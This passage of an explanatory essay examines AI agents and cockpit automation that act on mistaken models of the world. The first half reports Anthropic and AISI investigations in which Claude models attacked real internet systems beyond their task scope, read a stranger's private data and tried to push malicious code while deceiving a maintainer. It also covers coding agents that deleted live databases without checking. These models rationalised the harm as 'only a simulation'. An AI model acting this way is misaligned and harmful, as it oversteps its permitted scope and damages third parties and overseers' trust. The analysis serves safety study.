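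The statement that the models had no internet access was an environment assumption. Such assumptions usually go unwritten. This one was written down, but Anthropic gave it to the models as a fact to rely on. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a badly configured network makes the statement false.

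The August post also named two faults in the models themselves, and the September assessment examined them in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic now thought its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because the evidence for them was what Claude said it believed.

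That evidence was the models' written reasoning, the text they produce between actions. It is useful, but it isn't always a full or faithful record of why a model acts. For the September assessment, the investigators applied the correction test by replaying the runs many times from chosen points with the evidence edited.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the year 2026

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI looked like the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that somebody had staged the whole environment. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the year shown on the computers it reached, 2026, as proof of the staging.

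The year Mythos 5 saw on the machines was correct. A language model's training text ends at some date, and unless told otherwise, the model may keep treating that date as the present, which is probably what happened here. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model wrote that security certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025. The internal research model also raised the possibility that it was in a "future-dated" replica of the world. Unlike Starliner's software, Mythos 5 did compare its stored date with outside evidence, but it gave that date more weight than the dates on all the machines it looked at.

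The investigators showed each output from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

Some of that gap is reasonable. The copies were asked directly, while the model in the test was not, and Anthropic had told it there was no internet. But enough evidence can outweigh such an assurance, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Suppose the assurance left a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet was real, and each output was four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs were independent, five of them would raise the chance to about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024, and ten would raise it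 above 99.9%.

The outputs were not independent, though, since a replica good enough to fake one website could presumably fake the next. After finding a number of real web domains, the model called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors. No further observation would have corrected it as long as it explained each one by assuming a better replica. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

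As the run went on, the agent became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked it whether they might. Around action 70, shortly after it settled on the plan to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the systems were real.

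The investigators replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, editing the preceding output to include signs of a real system. With these edits, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as without them. Edits at an earlier point in the run, before the model had done anything harmful, also made no clear difference to its actions.

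A single line had more effect when it stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that wording, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The investigators also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since then, and in 40% when it had taken three. The model could still read the reminder in every case. Anthropic calls this decline a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also shaped how the model interpreted new evidence.

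One exchange shows why the sincerity of the belief may matter less than it first seems. Asked how likely it was that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it revised the figure to 1–2% or less. Let *V* be the value of getting the flag in a simulation and *H* the harm of attacking a real target. At 5%, going ahead is worthwhile only if

0.95 × *V* > 0.05 × *H*

so *H* would have to be less than 19 times *V*. A flag in a practice exercise is worth very little, and a stranger's database is worth a good deal more than 19 times very little. The model replied that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself. That was true, but it wanted the account in order to publish the package. When the investigators pressed it in this way, it withdrew its earlier doubt in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

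Mythos 5 was therefore only partly literal-minded. Its actions fitted a false model, but literal-minded automation can't tell that its model is wrong, and the unambiguous line was enough to stop Mythos 5. It could read the evidence correctly when it had nothing to gain from misreading it. It resembles the biased file-deleting agent in that it needed such plain proof before it stopped.

### The other three models

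The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and made more effort to find out where it was. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model came across the open internet while searching for it. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) testing whether this was the real internet. Some of the evidence suggested a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When the investigators replayed the deliberation, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

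Near the end, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better. But it looked more like luck after replays from the same point, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions. If the chances are not independent, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

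This model did respond to correction. When the investigators inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it backed off every time. When they changed the instructions so that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. When they gave it only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. This model was more literal-minded than Mythos 5 because its attack depended on the false belief, although that belief came partly from its drive to finish the task.

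When the investigators questioned Opus 4.7, it identified its target as real in 89% of answers, and in 75% of answers to another question it claimed to have permission. It had reasoned that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. The model acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays, with or without an added record showing that the business was several years old. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading without altering anything, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

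Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about permission, and it acted differently once that mistake was corrected. In this respect it was literal-minded, but it was also careless. Unlike a thermostat, it could question its own assumptions, yet it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the investigators asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none.

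The early version of Opus 4.6 may be the closest of the four to plain literal-mindedness. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into a stranger's computer and read one person's private information. It treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in 1%. The judgement is provisional because Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

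### Where the expectation may have come from

Much of a Claude model's training takes place in mock-ups of websites and programs, where the thought "this is only a simulation" is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that thought to justify something reckless or dishonest. In one, it decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic suspects that such training may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, which would be another case of distribution shift.

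That can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on. Anthropic found no definite root cause, but one likely contributor was leaving out exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and it released the one without, which employees found more usable. It now calls the omission a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model scored about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and a version trained on a wider set of such exercises scored about 2.8.

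Anthropic describes several weaknesses in these results. Most replays began in the middle of a run, so the model may have carried on partly because its earlier actions were already in the transcript. Other AI models graded most of the answers, and people could check only some of them. The wording of a question often changed the reply. Tools for reading the models' internal states gave slight signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but these tools sometimes produce false information. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

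The company was also investigating its own product. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

### A test with no false statement in it

In late July 2026, Mythos 5 took part in cyber tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

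In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. In August, AISI could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this further with simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

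This is stronger evidence against the false-belief reading than anything in the July incidents. It isn't conclusive, because a question about harm can prompt the model to consider something it would not have considered during the task. Still, a system that answers correctly whenever asked already has the information it needs. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model describes everything as a simulation in its reasoning.

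### Newer models

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Such a test can't distinguish a model that would attack real people from one that has correctly recognized the test. Replaying the original transcripts avoids part of this problem, because the evidence in them came from the real internet. When the replay started from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 declined to continue about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and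 Opus 5 every time. But when it started from the point where the internal research model began to attack other companies' systems, Opus 5 hardly ever declined.

Later models seem to act more often on a suspicion that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) cites this figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic did not report whether the belief made the behaviour better or worse.

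Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave, already contains a sensible rule for this situation. Under it, a model may suspect a test, but it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed the rule would have stopped even if it saw only a 5% chance that PyPI was genuine, so it would not have needed to work out whether it was.

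### Coding agents that deleted live data

A similar confusion is possible in more common uses of AI agents, such as managing files and databases. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, described such a case in April 2026. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials and, without asking, deleted a storage volume to fix it. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the company's live database, along with the backups stored with it.

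When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is again a model's after-the-fact account of its own beliefs, and it deserves the same caution as the reasoning that misled Anthropic in July. But the simple explanation fits well here, because deleting a disposable test volume is ordinary housekeeping and destroying the customer records did nothing to help the agent with its task.

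Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, published an account of a similar loss earlier in 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that manages rented cloud equipment and keeps a file listing what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind. Without it, Terraform applied the closed-world assumption and began building a second copy of everything. He interrupted it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and supplied the old file.

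The agent put the old file in place and had Terraform destroy everything on the list. It was right to try to remove the duplicates, and the list was accurate, but the agent didn't realize that the list described the live site. Terraform deleted two and a half years of students' coursework, along with the automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands without reviewing them.

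## Why the people in charge notice late

Grigorev could have saved his students' coursework by reading one command before it ran. Other people were watching their automation when it went wrong, with the evidence on their screens, and still stepped in too late. Much of what researchers know about why this happens comes from airliners, where computers took over a large part of the flying in the 1980s.

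### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on years of interviews, surveys and simulator tests with pilots. It describes cockpit automation that had strong authority, sometimes gave no indication of what it was doing, and was hard to direct when time was short, meaning that a pilot could know what she wanted it to do but be unable to find the right command quickly.

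A rescue works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to redirect < time until harm

People take longer to notice and understand a problem when an automated system gives little sign of what it is doing, and longer to redirect it when its controls are clumsy. A system with more authority can also do more damage per second, which leaves less time to prevent harm. If it acts without a new instruction, the pilot can be slower to notice, having no particular reason to check the display. The 737 MAX crews faced a system that was silent, clumsy to control and powerful.

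Even when a crew knows what it wants the autopilot to do, clumsy controls can make it hard to get the autopilot to do it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, surveyed pilots of an earlier Boeing, the 737-300. Six reported trouble getting out of approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. In one case, a controller told the crew to stop descending and turn left. The crew tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems.

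Switching everything off is a common last resort, but Woods and Sarter point out that the person then has to take over the whole job in a worsening situation, without the tools that normally help.

### How an automation surprise unfolds

A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system tries to do and how it interprets commands. An airliner's autopilot has many modes and can switch between some of them without a command from the pilot.

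Suppose a 737-300 pilot sets the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate that the engines can't sustain. The aircraft slows down, and when its speed leaves the permitted range, the autopilot switches to a mode that protects the speed and lets the rate of climb vary. A few letters change on the flight display. The pilot still expects the rate she chose, and she notices that something is different only when the climb changes sharply. The survey collected 28 reports of surprises from automatic mode changes, and this mode change was the most common.

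Woods and Sarter call such an event an automation surprise. They found that crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft might fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time to recover.

Another crew in the survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000. They did not update the cruising altitude in the flight computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its speed limit.

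### What pilots knew about their modes

*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) defines mode awareness as knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. For their 1993 report, Sarter and Woods had measured it in 20 airline pilots, who each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen flew the 737-300 for a living, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat while an observer introduced faults.

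Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse when asked what the automation would do in less common situations.

| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
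| Name all three ways to leave approach mode after it has locked on to the runway beams | 3 |
| Explain how the computer controls speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 |

The takeoff question shows how a small gap in knowledge could matter. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it didn't know what it was for.

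The observer also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Symbols disappeared from the main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at it. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots get by with a few familiar methods, so ordinary flights seldom expose what they have misunderstood.

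The study was small, the pilots were volunteers, and several of the counts come from spoken answers rather than actions under pressure. The pilots also worked without an ordinary colleague who might have caught a mistake. The results therefore don't show how often such gaps cause accidents. Woods and Sarter say that most of these breakdowns have no serious consequences, because experienced crews usually make up for them.

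### The China Airlines 747

An autopilot can hide the effects of a fault that grows slowly. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines 747 was cruising over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged, according to Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989).

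In simplified form,

visible deviation = disturbance − autopilot's correction

Suppose the disturbance grows by one unit a minute and the autopilot can correct up to 20 units. For 20 minutes the aircraft flies straight. After 21 minutes the deviation is one unit, which looks like the start of a small problem. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the correction disappears and she suddenly has to deal with all 21 units. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

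According to the NTSB, the China Airlines crew knew that the engine had lost power and were trying to restart it, but they did not realise how close they were to losing control. The aircraft rolled over after the captain disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Norman overstates the crew's ignorance when he presents them as unaware of the developing problem, but his main point still holds, because they knew about the engine without knowing how much the autopilot was compensating.

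### Too much automation or too little feedback

Norman blamed such accidents on poor feedback, while many people at the time blamed "overautomation", which had taken pilots out of the work of flying. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The captain is just as uninvolved in the flying, but as the aircraft pulls harder to one side, the first officer will probably remark that he keeps having to correct it.

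He supported this with a pilot's report from 1987 about an autopilot that was compensating, without alerting the crew, for a fuel leak that had made one wing lighter. The flight engineer noticed the level falling in a tank that should not have been supplying the engines and told the captain, though he didn't know the cause. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the crew found the leak.

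The turned wheel had been visible to everyone in the cockpit, so having the information was not enough to make them notice the problem. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report of the original incident. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data from observability, which depends on how much work it takes to understand what the data mean. The Royal Majesty's officers also had data available, as two small abbreviations on a screen.

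Norman thought automation had reached an awkward middle stage in which it could take over the work but not report on it sensibly. He wanted it to be either simpler or more intelligent. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one known problem, such as an unusually large correction, but nobody knew how to do this for problems in general. Adding alarms would not help, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. He also explained that designers neglected feedback because the machine could do its job without it.

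Human partners do not always give reliable feedback either. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer warned that they were too low but was not alarmed by the lack of reply, because this captain rarely answered. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman used the Cape Cod crash to show that poor feedback can cause a crash without any automation. It also shows that the talkative first officer he imagined was idealised.

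Today's AI agents can produce the running commentary that Norman wanted, but somebody still has to read it. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' reasoning during the security tests but did not notice the intrusions at the time.

### Automation bias

Better feedback won't help a supervisor who accepts the machine's answer anyway. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system.

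In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

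Experts are susceptible too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% overall, against 85% for the others. Because half of their advice was still correct, the drop on the three altered cases was probably larger than the overall 12-point gap.

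These experiments don't always show what the person was thinking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with misplaced trust. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion has the contrary evidence in the image in front of her, but her answer alone doesn't show whether she missed it or saw it and deferred to the machine.

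Deferring isn't always foolish. Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in 1,000, its supervisor gives the wrong answer to one in 50, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong:

chance that it is the machine = (0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 5%

A supervisor who always defers to the machine will be right in about 95% of disagreements, but she will never correct its errors. To catch them, she has to gather more evidence when she disagrees with it, and she may not have time.

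The calculation also assumes that the machine is equally reliable in all conditions. A literal-minded system makes more errors when its assumptions about the environment are wrong, so its average error rate is a poor guide to its reliability on an unusual day. The psychologist Shayne Loft has observed that aviation and defence personnel often learn when their automation is likely to fail. He contrasts this with most laboratory studies, including his own, in which failures occur at random and participants can learn only how often they happen.

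People can also come to trust a system too much after long periods without trouble. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system and reported that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues report that American regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla added more prominent alerts and other controls in December 2023. Four months later, the regulators opened a new investigation that covered that update.

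### Whether automation that works as designed has failed

Woods and Sarter collected designers' reactions to evidence of misunderstandings between crews and automation. Some replied that the system had "performed as designed", or blamed erratic behaviour by the crew. On this narrow view, automation fails only when a part breaks or the software departs from its specification. This definition is clear, and an engineer can test whether such a failure has occurred.

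Dekker and Woods reply that this argument rests on too narrow a definition of the automation. The system a company puts into service includes the sensors, the alerts and the controls people use to intervene. Leaving them out makes the automation look more reliable than it is and hides how much help its supervisors need.

Operators also tend to use the wider definition of failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators care about what the automation does for them, so they regard any loss of support or wrong action as a failure. The paper cites the 737 MAX that lost a fuselage panel in January 2024. A mechanism opened the cockpit door when the cabin lost pressure, apparently as its designers intended, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

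Jackson's distinction between a specification and a requirement resolves part of the disagreement. People who take the narrow view judge a machine by whether it met its specification, while operators judge it by whether it met the requirement. The A320's braking system at Warsaw met its specification but not the requirement.

Whether people say the automation failed affects who gets the blame. If it did not fail, the people working with it are the obvious ones to blame, and knowing how an accident ended makes their mistakes look worse. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes a study in which anaesthetists rated the same care by other doctors as substandard more often when they read that the patient had come to harm.

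Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a definition that researchers could use in experiments. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that definitions can be too broad as well as too narrow, and either fault makes it harder to explain how people respond to failures. They proposed four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A component or function stops working properly | An autopilot loses electrical power |
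| Systemic failure | Equipment, logic and functions interact badly | An autopilot conceals an engine's loss of power |
| Interaction breakdown | People can't follow or direct the automation | An autopilot changes mode and the pilot doesn't notice |
| Human or organisational slip | A mistake or poor policy leads to misuse | A pilot switches the autopilot off by accident |

The categories can overlap. The Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam involved both a systemic failure, because the autothrottle acted on a false height reading, and an interaction breakdown, because the crew did not notice that the autothrottle had entered its landing mode.

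Other researchers wanted to move the boundary again. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* places failures within a larger system of several people and machines. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human performance specialists should focus on whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, even when the automation is working as designed.

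Skraaning and Jamieson complained that Dekker and Woods's vivid vocabulary was hard to turn into experiments. This is only partly fair, because Sarter and Woods had tested pilots' knowledge of modes three decades earlier, and an experimenter can vary how much authority a system has or how clearly it displays a change. It is harder to create a realistic situation in which every component works and the system still does the wrong thing.

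### The missing experiments

Few driving studies have included failures in which a car acts as designed on a mistaken model of the road. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and placed 93 failure events in Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. Eighty-two were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures, the category that includes acting on a mistaken model.

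Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected that most experiments switched the automation off without explanation. The review partly contradicted this but supported their broader complaint that the experiments lacked variety. de Winter, Stanton and Eisma had argued in 2021 that most experiments on drivers taking over from automation bore little resemblance to real automated driving. Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may lack the money for more realistic failures, have to guess how new systems will fail, or choose familiar scenarios for convenience.

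Driving experiments therefore provide little evidence about how soon people notice systemic failures, or which warnings would help them. Skraaning and his colleagues have begun testing such failures with operators in a simulated nuclear control room. They want to find out whether these failures cause operators problems before looking for remedies.

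## Ways to make a machine check its model against the world

Better displays and training help people notice a false model once the machine has started acting on it. Engineers can also try to keep the false model from forming, or limit what the machine can do with it. They start before the machine goes into service, by asking which errors in its model would be dangerous.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

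Safety engineers traditionally looked for parts that might fail. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, starts with an accident and works down to the failures that could combine to cause it. In an early example, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve sticks while any one of three other parts fails to shut off the gas.

The method suits tanks, but it does not readily cover a machine whose parts all work. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe hire cars in Washington State with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the movement of the ferries triggered the device. The disabled cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks came. Disabling a car would have been right if a thief had been towing it away.

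In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that around 2000, engineers' diligent safety analyses didn't seem to have much effect on accidents, and she concluded that the analyses rested on an outdated idea of what causes them. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. For example, a chemical reactor is safe as long as a controller keeps its pressure below a certain value. The controller may be a program, an operator or a manager, and Leveson calls its internal model a process model. Accidents can still happen because parts break, but they can also happen because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the process model was wrong from the start.

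### What would make a train close its doors on someone?

Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2012) applies it to a train door controller in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. A passenger might fall out, a closing door might hit somebody, or people might be unable to leave in an emergency. Next they draw the control loop, with the commands that go to the doors and the signals that come back. They then ask of each command whether harm could follow if the controller

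- doesn't give it when it is needed,
- gives it when it is unsafe,
- gives it too early, too late or out of order, or
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe action, including what false belief would make it look right to the controller. The explanation in the first row below is Thomas's, and the other rows cover the same question for other unsafe actions on his list.

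| Unsafe action | False belief | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the doors on a passenger | The doorway is clear | The sensor has failed, or its signal is late |
| Opens the doors while the train is moving | The train has stopped | The wheels have locked and are sliding, so their speed reads zero |
| Opens the doors away from a platform | The train is at a platform | The stored position is out of date |
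| Keeps the doors shut during a fire | There is no emergency | The designers left out the signal |

The sliding wheels would give false information even to a controller with no faulty parts, much as wet tyres could make the wheel-speed test at Warsaw give the wrong result.

Thomas also makes the search for unsafe actions more systematic by listing the contexts in which the controller might give a command. Three facts matter for opening the train doors: whether the train is moving, whether it is lined up with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Each is either true or false, so there are eight contexts. Opening the doors is hazardous if the train is moving or not lined up with a platform, and keeping them shut is hazardous in any emergency. In three of the eight contexts both choices are hazardous, as when a burning train has stopped in a tunnel. Someone has to decide which danger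 is worse, and that is much easier before the controller is built.

The designers then turn the answers into requirements. One fairly obvious requirement is that the doors stay shut while the train is moving. The column of causes suggests less obvious ones, such as measuring the train's speed without relying on its wheels. The designers could also make the doors reopen when they meet resistance, so that a mistaken model of the doorway does less harm.

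The team that reviewed the Mars Polar Lander did half of this analysis when it listed early engine shutdown as a danger. STPA would also have required the team to ask what could make the software register a landing too soon, and the team might then have found the false signal from the legs.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, wrote in 2018 that in every comparison it had found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, they referred readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

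Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), is more cautious. She writes that scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, are very rare and that most have weaknesses. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow. In the comparison she considers best, both methods were applied to the design of part of a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team studied the design before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit shut down. This contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire later analysed the same design and found the problem. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant.

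That is a good result for STPA, but the test case favoured it. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have done better on that point. A fairer trial would use many plants, including some where STPA was used first and missed something. Thomas himself also appears to have co-written the study.

More fundamentally, analysts can question only the assumptions they know they are making. Thomas criticises fault trees because they depend on the author's mental picture of the system, with no way to check that they include every cause. STPA prompts analysts to look in more places, but they still have to think of specific causes, such as the sliding wheels, themselves.

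In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart. Operators were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once found no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene did react, producing gas, and an automatic system that was keeping liquid out of the exhaust also trapped the gas. According to Leveson, the safety equipment worked as its designers intended until the reactor burst.

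The assumption was still true at the design stage, so an analysis then would have found good evidence for it. Leveson therefore proposes that companies keep the list of assumptions and watch for changes that could make them false. At Moerdijk, that would have meant checking the catalyst whenever its composition changed.

### Two sensors, three sensors

Once a machine is in use, the simplest way to check a sensor reading is to compare it with another sensor's. When two sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, which is why the redesigned MCAS switches off when its vanes disagree. With three sensors, the machine can use the reading that two of them agree on and keep running.

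Suppose each sensor has a probability *p* of failing during a journey. If the failures are independent,

chance that two or more of the three fail ≈ 3*p*²

When *p* is 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. If 5% of failures have a common cause, such as ice, that disables all three sensors together, the chance of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. This brings the total to about 53 in a million. Adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same kind would barely help, because the ice would disable those too.

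Majority voting can even reject the one good sensor. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at about the same angle while it was climbing away from Bilbao. The flight computers relied on the frozen pair and pushed the nose down until the crew switched off part of the system.

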